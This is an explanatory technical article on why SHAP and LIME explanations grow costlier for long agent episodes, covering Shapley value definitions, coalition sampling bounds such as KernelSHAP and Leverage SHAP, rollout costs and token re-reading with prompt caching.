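# Why SHAP and LIME cost more on longer sequences of decisions

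## What do SHAP and LIME compute for a sequence of decisions?

SHAP and LIME explain an output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a positive or negative number for its contribution to that output. A bank that has refused a loan could use either method to see how much the applicant's income and short credit history each contributed to the model's score. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) as a way to explain any classifier, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). In their general form, the methods don't require access to the inside of the model. The user removes many different combinations of input parts and records how the output changes.

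That procedure suits single predictions. An agent is harder to explain because it makes many decisions in a row. At each step it receives an observation of the state of its environment and takes an action. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. One run from start to finish is an *episode* (or trajectory), and the number of steps in it, T, is the *horizon*. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from numerical rewards, the *return* is the sum of the rewards, often with later ones given less weight. An agent built on a language model may have no rewards, only a verdict at the end on whether the task succeeded. Either the return or the verdict can serve as the *outcome* to explain.

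### The Shapley value

SHAP takes its numbers from a rule that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. In an explanation, a *player* is any unit that can receive credit, such as a feature of the input or a step of an episode. A *coalition* S is a set of players that stay as they were while the user removes the rest, and the *coalition value* v(S) is the expected outcome when only the players in S stay. (Reinforcement learning has a "value function" of its own, the expected return from a state, which is a different thing.) Adding player i to a coalition changes its value by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the player's *marginal contribution*. The *Shapley value* of player i is the average of that change over all the orders in which n players can join:

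$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here N is the set of all players, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Shapley values always add up to the *total effect*, D = v(N) − v(∅), the outcome with every player kept minus the outcome with none kept. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek explain in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) that this is the only division that has this property, treats interchangeable players alike, gives zero to a player that never changes the value of any coalition, and is linear when one game is a weighted sum of others. Since v determines the division, nearly all the real choices are in defining v, and evaluating it takes most of the computation.

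For an agent that fails after two steps, let v(S) be the probability of failure when the steps in S keep their recorded actions. Suppose v(none) = 0.1, v(step 1) = 0.3, v(step 2) = 0.2 and v(both) = 0.9. If step 1 is added first, it raises the probability of failure by 0.2, and step 2 then raises it by 0.6. If step 2 is added first, it raises the probability by 0.1, and step 1 then raises it by 0.7. The averages over the two orders are 0.45 for step 1 and 0.35 for step 2, which sum to 0.8, the total increase from v(none) to v(both).

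Most of the added risk in this example comes from the two steps together, so methods that change one step at a time miscount it. Removing each step separately from the full record lowers the risk by 0.7 for step 1 and 0.6 for step 2, or 1.3 in all, which exceeds the total effect of 0.8. Adding each step separately to an empty record raises the risk by 0.2 and 0.1, or 0.3 in all, which leaves most of the effect unexplained. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) tested a Shapley estimator on a simulated three-step process whose outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. The estimator assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to those two steps and about 0 to the idle step, and the sum of 0.909 was very close to the true total effect of 0.91.

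The exact formula for Shapley values uses the value of every coalition. The number of coalitions grows from 4 with two players to 1,048,576 with twenty, so in practice SHAP estimates the Shapley values from a sample of coalitions.

### LIME as a weighted fit

LIME is a *local surrogate* method: it fits a simple model, usually linear, to the complex model's outputs near one input. Write each coalition as a row z of ones and zeros, with a one for each player kept. The user evaluates many such rows and then chooses the weights of a linear function g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ to minimise

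$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\bigl[v(z) - g(z)\bigr]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

The factor π(z) makes rows that resemble the original input count more, and Ω penalizes complexity. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the usual choice of a sparse linear model, one with few non-zero weights. The fitted weights are the attributions, as the review *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes.

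These weights need not sum to the total effect. In the two-step example, if the full record has a weight of 1, each one-step coalition ½ and the empty one ¼, and there is no penalty, the fit gives 0.53 to step 1 and 0.43 to step 2. Together that is about 0.97, compared with a total effect of 0.8.

Lundberg and Lee found the weights that repair this. Their version, *KernelSHAP*, is also a weighted linear regression on coalitions, but it makes the fitted line agree exactly with v at the empty and full coalitions and weights a coalition of k players in between by (n−1) / [C(n,k) · k · (n−k)], where C(n,k) is the number of coalitions of that size. On the four numbers above it returns 0.45 and 0.35. The two methods therefore consume the same raw material, a list of coalition values, and differ in how they weight it. (LIME's usual weighting has a problem of its own when there are many steps.)

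### Who the players are

An episode with d features per observation offers three natural kinds of player. The table counts them for 60 steps and 10 features.

| Player | Number of players | With T = 60, d = 10 | Possible coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of one state | d | 10 | 1,024 |
| A whole step | T | 60 | about 10¹⁸ |
| One feature at one step | dT | 600 | about 10¹⁸⁰ |

Most applications of SHAP to reinforcement learning have used the features of one state. *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, by Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, explained single actions of simulated robots and a lunar lander using 8 to 27 observed quantities. If an agent acts only on its current observation, such an explanation takes as much computation at step 10 as at step 900. Explaining every action in the episode multiplies the computation by T, so it grows only linearly.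 If the quantity to explain is the return, the players are still d features, but each coalition value depends on everything that happens afterwards. Engelhardt and colleagues mention the episode return as an alternative to the action but leave it for future work because it requires more computation.

A model with memory is an exception, since its input at a single decision includes the past. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) explains a recurrent network that scored bank accounts for signs of takeover by fraudsters. A recurrent network reads a sequence one event at a time and carries forward a summary of the past, called the hidden state. Plain KernelSHAP perturbs only the latest event, so it assigns nothing to earlier ones. Treating the hidden state as one extra feature would give a single number for the entire past. TimeSHAP instead perturbs the whole sequence, and its players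 can be features (each blanked in every event), whole events, or cells (one feature in one event).

Players can also be coarser. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) is about robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Each player there is one phase of the behaviour paired with one type of input.

### How to remove a player

*Masked replay* means blanking parts of a recorded sequence and running the model on it again. TimeSHAP replaces the features of each removed event with their averages over the training data. The value of a coalition S, written v(S), is the fraud score the network gives the edited sequence. Scoring each coalition takes one pass of the network over the sequence.

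*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes three ways to replace a removed feature: a fixed reference value, random values drawn without regard to the remaining features, and random values drawn to be consistent with them. The two kinds of random draw are equivalent only when the features are independent of one another. Suppose a model uses feature 1 and ignores feature 2, but the two are correlated. Consistent draws can give feature 2 some credit because it carries information about feature 1. Independent draws give it none, but they can produce states that could never occur, and a policy's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret.

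Masked replay suits the fraud model well because the model takes the account history as input and does not produce it. In an agent's record, however, later steps depend on earlier ones. If the user blanks step 3 and replays the rest, steps 4 to T still show what the agent did after the real step 3. The result describes how the model's final output depends on the record, not how the episode would have gone without step 3.

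This requires a *rollout*, a run of the agent and its environment forward from some point to a new outcome. In Shah's method, the steps in S keep their recorded actions, the policy draws new actions at the other steps, and v(S) is the share of K rollouts that end badly. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey of language-model agents, describes the single-event version, which deletes, replaces or neutralises one event, re-executes the episode from there, and compares the result with the original.

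Redrawing one step of a rollout can remove something that a later step depends on, a difficulty that a loan application does not have. Suppose a customer-support agent looked up an order at step 1 and refunded it at step 2. In a rollout that redraws step 1, the agent may ask the customer for an order number instead. Keeping step 2 then means refunding an order that nobody has looked up.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) keeps a recorded action only if the new run is in exactly the same state as the recorded one at that step, and otherwise draws an action from the policy. (The paper's notation lists the replaced actions, whereas S here lists the kept ones.) In the small environments of the paper's experiments, a run can leave the recorded path and later rejoin it by chance. A language-model agent mostly cannot, because its state includes the full message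 history, so one changed message makes every later state different. For such an agent, the rule would make v(S) depend almost entirely on how many opening steps remain unchanged. Step j could receive credit only in orderings that add all the earlier steps before it, which is one in every j orderings, so late steps would be at a heavy disadvantage.

Shah's definition has no such condition, so a kept step stays at its recorded action whatever came before it. This protects late steps but risks scoring episodes that make no sense. It is not obvious which definition is better, and the two can give different Shapley values for the same failure. *IMPACT-VLA* avoids the problem by using inputs as the players. When a block is kept, the robot receives the true current input at that phase of the new run, so there is no old action to replay. If the new run outlasts the recorded one, the method treats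 the final phase as continuing until the run ends.

### Behaviour, prediction and outcome

Whether an explanation needs rollouts depends on what it explains. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek distinguish three targets of explanation in their framework, SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning). In each case, the players are the features of one state s.

*Behaviour* is the probability that the agent takes action a in s. To compute v(S), one averages the policy's probability of a over the states that the agent visits and that match s on the kept features. *Prediction* is an estimate of the return, for instance the output of a trained value function, and one averages that estimate over the same matching states. *Outcome* is the expected return itself. Here Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, write the coalition value as

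$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\,[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,]$$

where G_t is the return from step t onwards, S_t is the state at that step (not a coalition), and μ is a modified policy that acts on the kept features alone whenever the agent is in s and on full information everywhere else.

Of the three, only the outcome requires continuing the episode. A different action at s leads to new states and rewards, and somebody has to simulate them or train a model to estimate them. Behaviour and prediction require only a set of visited states and some calls to a network.

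Explaining the targets that take less computation does not show how features affect the outcome. In an example from Beechey and colleagues, a car follows road signs that show a direction and a distance. It loses 1 point per move and gains 10 for arriving. At the first junction, both turns lead to the goal in the same number of moves. Direction and distance each receive 0.25 for the car's choice to turn right, but both receive 0 for the outcome, because the return is 8 whatever the car sees. At the next junction, a wrong turn takes the car off the map and ends the episode. The expected return there is 9 if the car can follow the direction on the sign and 4 if it must guess, so if the car uses only the direction, that feature receives credit for the full 5-point difference.

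*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023), an earlier paper from the same research group, gives a clearer example. In it, a noughts-and-crosses agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent. Every game is a draw, so the value function predicts 0 in every position, and every square gets zero credit for the prediction, including the two that show the agent it must block. An agent that could not see those two squares might well fail to block, and lose. The paper also defines a global version of the outcome target, which hides features in every state instead of one.

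### The cost of an explanation

A rollout does not reveal v(S) directly. Where the outcome is success or failure, it yields a single 1 or 0, and estimating the probability behind it takes repeated rollouts of the same coalition. The bill for explaining an outcome is therefore a product:

$$\text{total cost} = \text{coalitions} \times \text{rollouts per coalition} \times \text{cost per rollout}$$

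Masked replay of a model without randomness needs only one run over the recorded sequence per coalition. Explaining an agent can take many more runs. With 1,000 coalitions, 20 rollouts of each and 50 steps per rollout, a single explanation takes a million agent steps, and a language-model agent makes at least one model call per step. The number of coalitions, the rollouts per coalition and the computation per rollout can all grow with the horizon T, and their effects multiply. If doubling T doubled all three, the explanation would take eight times as much computation.

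## How many coalitions must be evaluated as the number of steps grows?

The exact Shapley formula requires the values of all 2ᵀ coalitions of T steps, so each additional step doubles the number of coalitions to evaluate. A 60-step episode has about 1.15 × 10¹⁸ coalitions, which would take about 36,500 years to evaluate at a million per second.

Sampling avoids this. A Shapley value is an average, and the sample that one needs to estimate an average depends on how much the individual values differ and how much error one accepts, but hardly at all on the size of the population. A pollster needs about as many respondents in a country of 100 million people as in a country of 10 million. To see what sampling costs, take whole steps as the players and suppose that evaluating a coalition gives its exact value. (Rollouts give noisy values, which adds a separate cost.)

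### Permutation sampling

The most direct method follows the definition of the Shapley value as an average over orders, or permutations, of the players. Shapley himself, with a co-author, used random sampling in 1960 to study voting power in the American electoral college, as Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation*, note. For an episode it works like this:

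1. Draw a random order of the T steps.
2. Evaluate the coalition with no steps kept.
3. Keep the steps one at a time in the drawn order, and evaluate the coalition after each addition.
4. Credit each step with the change in coalition value when it joined.
5. Repeat with new orders, and average each step's credits.

One walk through an order takes T + 1 evaluations and yields a marginal contribution for every step. Each intermediate value is used in two consecutive differences, so the walk takes about half as many evaluations as computing the differences separately. The first and last coalitions are the same in every walk, so later walks need only T − 1 new evaluations. The credits sum exactly to the total effect D, even after a single walk.

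The individual credits can still be far from the Shapley values. In the earlier two-step example, a single walk gives step 1 a credit of either 0.2 or 0.7, depending on which step joins first, while its Shapley value is 0.45. There must be enough walks to average out this dependence on the order.

### How many permutations are enough?

Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, answer this with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of m independent draws can stray from the true mean. If a step's marginal contributions all lie in an interval of width r, the chance that its estimate is wrong by ε or more satisfies

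$$\Pr\bigl(|\hat\phi - \phi| \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2m\varepsilon^2}{r^2}\right)$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure probability δ and solving for m gives m = r² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). This formula does not include the number of steps because it applies to only one step.

An explanation has T estimates, and any of them could be wrong. The same walks can serve all the steps, but each step should then have a failure probability of at most δ/T. The probabilities of the separate failures add up to at most δ, even though the estimates share their walks and so are not independent. Putting δ/T in place of δ gives

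$$m = \frac{r^2 \ln(2T/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

Suppose the outcome is the probability of failure. Coalition values then lie between 0 and 1 and marginal contributions between −1 and 1, so r = 2. The table shows how many coalition evaluations are needed for all T estimates to be within 0.05 of the true values with 95% probability (ε = δ = 0.05).

| Steps, T | All coalitions | Permutations, m | Evaluations, about mT |
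|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 4,790 | 48,000 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 6,640 | 660,000 |
| 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ | 8,480 | 8.5 million |

Making the episode a hundred times longer increases the number of permutations by only 77%, so nearly all the growth in evaluations comes from the length of each walk. The number of evaluations no longer grows exponentially with the number of steps. For episodes of up to 16 steps, however, evaluating every coalition takes fewer evaluations than meeting this guarantee.

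The bound is also pessimistic, because it allows for marginal contributions that range from −1 to 1, and most vary much less. Maleki and colleagues show that σ²/(δε²) permutations are enough for one step if the user knows the variance σ² of its marginal contributions. With a standard deviation of 0.1, that is 80 permutations, compared with about 2,950 from the Hoeffding formula. But the user rarely knows the variance in advance, and an estimate from the first few walks will miss a rare but large contribution, the kind one would expect from a step that matters only in combination with several others.

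### How KernelSHAP uses each evaluation for every step

Permutation sampling uses each intermediate value in only two estimates, those for the step that has just joined the coalition and the step that joins next. This wastes information. The value of a coalition that keeps 40 of 100 steps reflects the presence of 40 and the absence of 60, so it could help estimate the contributions of all 100.

KernelSHAP makes use of that. As the previous section explained, it fits a weighted linear model to coalition values and forces the model to agree with v at the empty and full coalitions. With many steps, the user fits the model to a sample. The procedure is to draw a coalition size k with probability proportional to 1/[k(T − k)], draw a coalition of that size at random, evaluate it, and repeat. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write the resulting problem as

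$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl[v(\varnothing) + z_j^{\top}\beta - v(z_j)\bigr]^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \beta_1 + \dots + \beta_T = D$$

where z_j is the row of ones and zeros for the j-th coalition and β holds the estimated Shapley values. The weights have disappeared because the sampling already follows them.

Covert and Lee also derive an *unbiased* version, whose estimates equal the true Shapley values on average over repeated runs. It replaces one quantity that KernelSHAP estimates from the sample, the share of coalitions that keep any given pair of steps, with its exact value. For this version the solution simplifies to

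$$\hat\phi_i = \frac{D}{T} + 2H\,(b_i - \bar b), \qquad H = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{T-1}$$

Here b_i is the sum of v(S) over the sampled coalitions that keep step i, divided by m, and b̄ is the average of b_i over all steps. Each step's estimate is an equal share of the total effect, adjusted up or down according to how b_i compares with b̄. A new coalition with a high value raises the estimates of the steps it keeps and lowers those of the steps it removes, so one evaluation updates the estimate for every step.

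The variance of the unbiased version of KernelSHAP is inversely proportional to the number of evaluations, so halving the error takes four times as many. The original version is harder to analyse, but its variance fell at the same rate in Covert and Lee's experiments, and its bias was negligible. On four datasets, the unbiased version needed 24 to about 1,270 times as many samples as the original to reach the same error.

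In *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a reason for a gap of this kind. They show that the main source of error in many estimators is sampling noise in v(S) − h(S), where h is an approximation to v that each method uses explicitly or implicitly. In original KernelSHAP, h is the best-fitting linear model, so only the part of v that a linear model cannot capture adds noise, whereas in the unbiased version h is zero, so all of v adds noise. If every step added a fixed amount to the outcome, original KernelSHAP would recover those amounts exactly from about T suitably varied coalitions, while the unbiased version would still have sampling noise after thousands.

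Covert and Lee use the 1/m rate to decide when to stop sampling. They stop when the largest standard deviation among the estimates falls below some fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest estimated Shapley values. Partway through a run, the user can apply the same rate to forecast the total number of samples needed. This forecast is more practical than a worst-case bound because it is based on the episode being explained.

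### Bounds for the whole vector

Theoretical guarantees for KernelSHAP are recent. When Musco and Witter first submitted *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), they knew of none for a finite sample. They proposed *Leverage SHAP*, which changes how often coalitions of each size are sampled. The *leverage score* of a row in a regression measures how much the fit depends on that row, and sampling rows in proportion to their scores is a standard way to solve a large regression from a small part of it. Computing the scores would normally require processing all 2ᵀ rows, which sampling is meant to avoid. Musco and Witter found that the score of a coalition of size k is 1 divided by the number of coalitions of that size, so the user can choose a size uniformly from 1 to T − 1 and then a coalition of that size at random.

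With 100 steps, KernelSHAP draws about 20% of its sample from coalitions that keep only one step or remove only one, compared with 2% for Leverage SHAP.

Musco and Witter proved that on the order of T log T + T/ε evaluations bring the regression's squared error within a factor 1 + ε of the smallest possible. Their theorem also implies a limit on the error in the Shapley values themselves, but this limit is not ε, and it becomes looser the further v is from a linear model.

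Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *Adalina*, bound the error in the Shapley values directly, and they bound it for the *whole vector*: the square root of the sum of the squared errors of all T estimates. The Hoeffding bound in the table is per step. The two standards are very different for long episodes, since 100 estimates that are each wrong by 0.05 give a whole-vector error of 0.5. If no coalition value exceeds C in size, unbiased KernelSHAP keeps the whole-vector error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ after

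$$\frac{4\,T\,K\,C^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\ \text{ evaluations, where}\quad K = \sum_{k=1}^{T-1}\frac{1}{q_k\,k\,(T-k)}$$

and q_k is the probability of drawing a coalition of size k. With KernelSHAP's usual distribution of sizes, K is about 2 ln T, so the bound is of order T log T / ε². The bound for leverage-score sampling has the same order with a larger constant. If q_k is proportional to 1/√[k(T − k)], a compromise between the two distributions, K never exceeds π² and the bound is of order T/ε². Li and colleagues prove that this choice minimises the bound.

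Removing the logarithm matters less in practice than it does in theory. At T = 1,000, K falls from about 15 to 9.3.

Adalina uses the compromise distribution and subtracts the running average of the sampled coalition values from each value. This reduces the noise but leaves the Shapley values unchanged, because a constant outcome gives every step zero credit. Adalina's bound is also of order T/ε², again if the outcomes are bounded. In the paper's experiments, which used decision-tree models with 32 to 3,072 features, unbiased KernelSHAP could estimate Shapley values significantly more accurately than Adalina. The version of KernelSHAP tested there subtracts an amount proportional to the number of players kept, which can approximate v more closely than a constant can.

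Li and colleagues' formula and permutation sampling can be compared by holding both to a whole-vector error of 0.05 with 95% confidence. For a probability of failure, subtracting ½ from every value makes C = ½, and the formula then gives about 72,000 evaluations at T = 10, 1.2 million at T = 100 and 14 million at T = 1,000. To guarantee the same error through the Hoeffding bound, permutation sampling would need to keep each step's error below 0.05/√T. That multiplies the number of permutations by T and brings the total at T = 1,000 to 8.5 billion evaluations. In the worst case, the number of evaluations for permutation sampling therefore grows roughly with T², and KernelSHAP needs fewer by a factor of about T because it reuses each evaluation.

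The worst case is an outcome that flips back and forth as steps join, but failures often follow a simpler pattern. Suppose that keeping one more recorded step never makes failure less likely. The contributions along a walk are then all non-negative and sum to at most 1, so their squares also sum to at most 1. The mean squared whole-vector error after m permutations is therefore at most 1/m for any T. A typical whole-vector error of 0.05 takes 400 permutations, or about 400,000 evaluations at T = 1,000. Real episodes will not always meet the condition, since an agent can make a mistake and then correct it, but the comparison shows how much of the 8.5 billion comes from allowing for unusual outcomes.

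If the user cares only about the error of a typical step, the number of evaluations needed barely grows with T. Li and colleagues' formula for the mean squared error implies that roughly 810 evaluations achieve an error of 0.05 at T = 100, and roughly 930 achieve it at T = 1,000. But a thousand errors of that size make a whole-vector error of about 1.6, and the total effect cannot exceed 1, so the estimates would be mostly noise. The whole-vector standard is therefore more useful for long episodes, and by that standard these bounds grow at least in proportion to T. Original KernelSHAP also needs at least T − 1 coalitions to determine the answer, because its regression has T unknowns and one constraint.

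### Pairs and strata

*Paired* or *antithetic* sampling is one of several techniques that get more accuracy from the same number of evaluations. It draws samples in opposite pairs so that their errors tend to cancel. In permutation sampling, each order is paired with its reverse. A step that joins early in one order joins late in the other, so if its contribution depends on how many steps are already present, one estimate will be too high and the other too low.

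If steps affect the outcome only individually and in pairs, averaging the two walks gives the exact Shapley values, because each step in a pair joins before the other in exactly one walk. This takes about 2T evaluations. The average is no longer exact when three steps must combine. If a failure occurs only when steps a, b and c are all kept, the last of the three to join receives all the credit. Drawing them in the order a, b, c and then in reverse gives ½ to c, ½ to a and nothing to b, when each should receive ⅓.

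Mitchell and colleagues compared the existing sampling methods on six datasets with 8 to 107 features, using tree models for which they could compute exact Shapley values. Of these methods, reversed pairs were the most accurate in every experiment. The researchers also extended the pairs to sets of up to 2(T − 1) permutations spread as evenly as possible, which were more accurate than pairs on all six datasets once the sample was large enough. At T = 1,000, one full set would take about 2 million evaluations. Another of their methods, kernel herding, chooses each new permutation to be unlike the earlier ones. In theory its error falls as 1/m instead of 1/√m, so high accuracy would take far fewer evaluations. It did well with 8 and 10 features but was less accurate than reversed pairs with 90 and 107.

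For KernelSHAP, the opposite of a coalition is its *complement*, which keeps exactly the steps that the coalition removes. Suppose every coalition had a value of 0.5. Each step should then get zero credit, but the unbiased version would still give more credit to steps that appeared in more of the sampled coalitions. Pairing each coalition with its complement removes this error because every step then appears equally often. Li and colleagues show that pairing lowers the mean squared error of unbiased KernelSHAP whenever v never changes sign, which is true of a probability of failure. When outcomes can be positive or negative, pairing can make the estimates worse.

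Covert and Lee found that pairing cut the number of samples the original KernelSHAP needed by an average factor of 9 across four datasets. In Musco and Witter's experiments, it reduced the squared error by a factor of roughly four or more. Neither result suggests that pairing changes how the required number of samples grows with T. Covert and Lee's smallest gain, a factor of 2.5, came from a model with 100 features, though four datasets are too few to establish a trend.

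*Stratified* sampling divides the possible samples into groups and draws a set number from each, which removes the error due to drawing too many from one group by chance. Maleki and colleagues proposed grouping a player's marginal contributions by the size of the coalition it joins. This helps if a step matters much more when many other steps are present. But T steps with T possible coalition sizes make T² groups, and each group must be sampled. Mitchell and colleagues put the minimum at 2T² samples and left the method out of their tests with 90 and 107 features for that reason. At T = 1,000, the minimum would be 2 million samples. This form of stratification can therefore make the number of samples grow with T² instead of T.

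KernelSHAP can stratify with fewer evaluations, because each coalition helps estimate the values of all the steps. It needs only T − 1 groups, one for each coalition size. Musco and Witter's released code for Leverage SHAP stratifies this way by fixing how many coalitions of each size to draw. Combined with pairing and leverage scores, this gave about half the error of the optimised KernelSHAP in the standard SHAP software, which already uses pairing. With ten evaluations per feature, Leverage SHAP's average squared error was at most 1.4% of the squared length of the true vector on all eight datasets. Ten evaluations per step would be 1,000 for an episode of 100 steps, far below the worst-case figures above. However, these tests used shallow tree models, and there is little reason to expect an agent's failures to be as close to linear.

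The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that further improvements of this kind will also mostly affect the constant. Once the sample is large enough, the mean squared error of each method they study is close to V/m, where V depends on how the method draws coalitions and on its approximation h. For the whole vector, V is normally of order T. A sample of order T log² T is large enough for Leverage SHAP, and one of order T log⁴ T for KernelSHAP. At these sizes V/m describes the error well, but the error may still be large. Their method, EASE, uses part of the budget for a pilot sample, from which it fits a first version of h and chooses the distribution of coalition sizes. It then draws the main sample from that distribution and chooses the final h by minimising an estimate of V. Liu and colleagues report that EASE has lower errors than existing methods with the same budget. A better choice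 of h makes V smaller, but V still grows with T unless h comes closer to v as episodes lengthen.

### Linear growth depends on bounded outcomes

The number of evaluations needed for a fixed absolute error therefore grows roughly linearly with T. That error is measured over the whole vector of attributions for KernelSHAP and its variants, and per step for permutation sampling. An episode ten times as long needs about ten times as many coalitions, or somewhat more where a logarithmic factor remains. Merging steps into fewer players would reduce the number. A fixed *relative* error is harder to achieve, because attributions tend to shrink when a failure has many causes. Musco and Witter note that estimating Shapley values to within a given percentage is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it efficiently for every v.

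All of this assumes that the range of outcomes stays the same as T grows. That is true of a probability of failure, which lies between 0 and 1 for an episode of any length, but it may not be true of a return. If an agent can earn between 0 and 1 point at every step, the return lies between 0 and T, and marginal contributions can range from −T to T. The r² in the Hoeffding formula then grows as T², and the number of evaluations needed for a fixed error in points grows roughly as T³. The ranking of methods can also change. Li and colleagues cite a case where outcomes grow in proportion to T and the compromise distribution does worse than leverage-score sampling by a factor of √T.

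Growth is linear again if the user accepts an error of 5% of the largest possible return instead of a fixed number of points. Discounting later rewards also makes growth linear eventually. If each reward counts 1% less than the one before, the return can never exceed 100 points, but r is then 200 instead of 2, so an error of 0.05 points takes 10,000 times as many permutations as an error of 0.05 in a probability.

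## What does one evaluation cost on a long episode?

Long episodes need more coalitions, and each coalition takes more computation to evaluate. The extra computation per coalition depends on whether the user replays a recording or lets the agent act again.

### Masked replay

In masked replay, the model reads an edited recording once and produces an output. A recurrent network, such as the fraud model that TimeSHAP explains, updates its hidden state once per event. Each update takes the same amount of computation however many events came before, so the computation for one coalition is proportional to T, the number of events in the episode.

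Most language models are transformers, which keep no fixed-size summary of the past. With full attention, a transformer compares each token (a word or part of a word) with every earlier token, so a recording of n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons. The rest of the computation is the same for every token, so it grows in proportion to n. Doubling the recording therefore multiplies the total computation by between two and four. *Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (Huang and Liu, 2026) reports measured speeds of 10,000 to 13,000 tokens per second for a model with 8 billion parameters reading contexts of 20,000 to 36,000 tokens. If attention had taken most of the time, the speed would have fallen by over 40% across that range, so the growth in reading time at these lengths was closer to linear than to quadratic.

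### Rollouts

A rollout calls the policy only at the steps outside S, but the environment has to carry out every action, because the state may have changed by the time a kept action is taken. In permutation sampling, a coalition keeps half the steps on average, so a rollout takes about T/2 policy calls and T environment steps. If the players are features instead of steps, the rollout has to call the policy at all T steps.

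For an agent with a small network and a fixed-size observation, every call takes the same amount of compute, so the compute for a rollout grows linearly with T. But the length of a rollout can vary, because the new run may finish early or take extra steps. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight language models four times on each of 500 software problems. On average, the most expensive of the four runs used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many.

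The environment can also take longer than the model. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) records 4,265 working sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. In those sessions, 4% of tool calls lasted more than a minute, but they accounted for 85% of the total tool time.

### Tokens that the model reads again

A language-model agent sends the whole conversation so far with each call. Suppose that every step adds h tokens, and count the task description as the first h. Call t then reads th tokens, and T calls read

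$$h(1 + 2 + \dots + T) = \frac{hT(T+1)}{2}$$

so the number of tokens grows with T² even though the number of calls grows with T.

Prompt caching makes most of this reading cheaper. The provider stores its computation for a prompt and reuses it if the next prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. According to *Silent and Costly* (2026), cached input costs roughly a tenth of the standard price. The model then processes each token afresh only once, which makes hT new tokens, and it reads the other hT(T − 1)/2 from the cache. If a cached token costs a fraction c of a new one, the input bill is equivalent to

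$$hT\left[1 + \frac{c\,(T-1)}{2}\right]\ \text{new tokens.}$$

The table gives the figures for h = 500 and c = 0.1, with a call at every step.

| Steps, T | Tokens read | New tokens | Bill with caching, in new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27,500 | 5,000 | 7,250 |
| 100 | 2.5 million | 50,000 | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 250 million | 500,000 | 25 million |

Beyond 21 steps, cached reads make up most of the bill, and they still grow with T². Caching therefore saves up to 90% of the input cost without changing how that cost grows in the long run. (A coalition that keeps half the steps needs about half the calls, which roughly halves the re-reading but also leaves the growth unchanged.)

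*FlowPlan* (2026) points out that caching lowers the price of repeated tokens but not their number. Caching also reduces computation. On Huang and Liu's server, reading a 21,600-token context took about 2 seconds without the cache and 0.15 seconds with it.

Caching often saves less in practice than in the ideal case. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) measured reductions of 41% to 80% in total cost across four models. In *TurnCost*, Kumar and Pandey (2026) simulated a near-perfect cache on 600 published coding runs and found that ignoring it would overstate the cost by a factor of about 7 on average, rising from 5.3 for runs under 40 turns to 8 for runs over 130.

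Kumar and Pandey also found that cost grew with the number of turns to the power 1.23, well below 2. Some of the cost, from output tokens and the fixed instructions at the start of each prompt, grows only linearly. The figure also comes from comparing different tasks, and the runs with the most turns had the smallest tool outputs, so the exponent for one task at different lengths might be higher.

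The context can't grow past the model's limit. As they approach it, many agents *compact* the conversation by replacing it with a summary, which happened in 9.7% of TraceLab sessions. An agent that compacts regularly has a bounded context, so the total amount it re-reads eventually grows in proportion to T.

Current runs are long enough for this to matter. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports five models' attempts at the software tasks in the DeepSWE benchmark. Dividing the reported totals by the 113 tasks gives averages per attempt of 53 steps and 3.1 million tokens for GPT 5.6 Luna, 136 steps and 17 million tokens for Claude Sonnet 5, and 148 steps and 17 million tokens for Qwen3.8 27B. One rollout of one coalition would use about as many steps and tokens as one of these attempts, minus whatever the user can reuse.

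Everyday use varies more. TraceLab sessions averaged 84 model calls, but most had far fewer, and about one in a hundred had more than 1,100. *TraceDance* (2026) reports an average of 23.7 agent turns in another collection of Claude Code sessions.

### How much of the recorded episode is reusable?

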